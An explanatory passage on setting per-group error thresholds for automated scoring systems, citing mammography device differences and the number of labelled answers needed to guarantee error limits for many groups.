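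If the score still ranks answers well within each group, setting a separate threshold for each group can help. Kelly and colleagues found that their system flagged 10.9% of the women scanned on a newer machine but 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer. In another study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

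Guaranteeing a separate error limit for each group takes many more labels. With a true error rate of 5% and a 10% limit, Priye and colleagues calculate that fifty groups need 450 labelled answers each, or 22,500 in total, compared with 179 when there is only one group. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. Merging groups with similar error rates reduces the number of labels needed, but the merged groups may have no practical meaning. When the researchers allowed merging only among related kinds of request, coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points.

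An operator who can't obtain guarantees can still look for the groups with the highest error rates. Checking 100 answers per group and flagging any group with at least 16 errors will almost always catch one with a 25% error rate. If all fifty groups have error rates of 10%, about two will still be flagged by chance, so the operator should label a second sample from each flagged group before changing its threshold.
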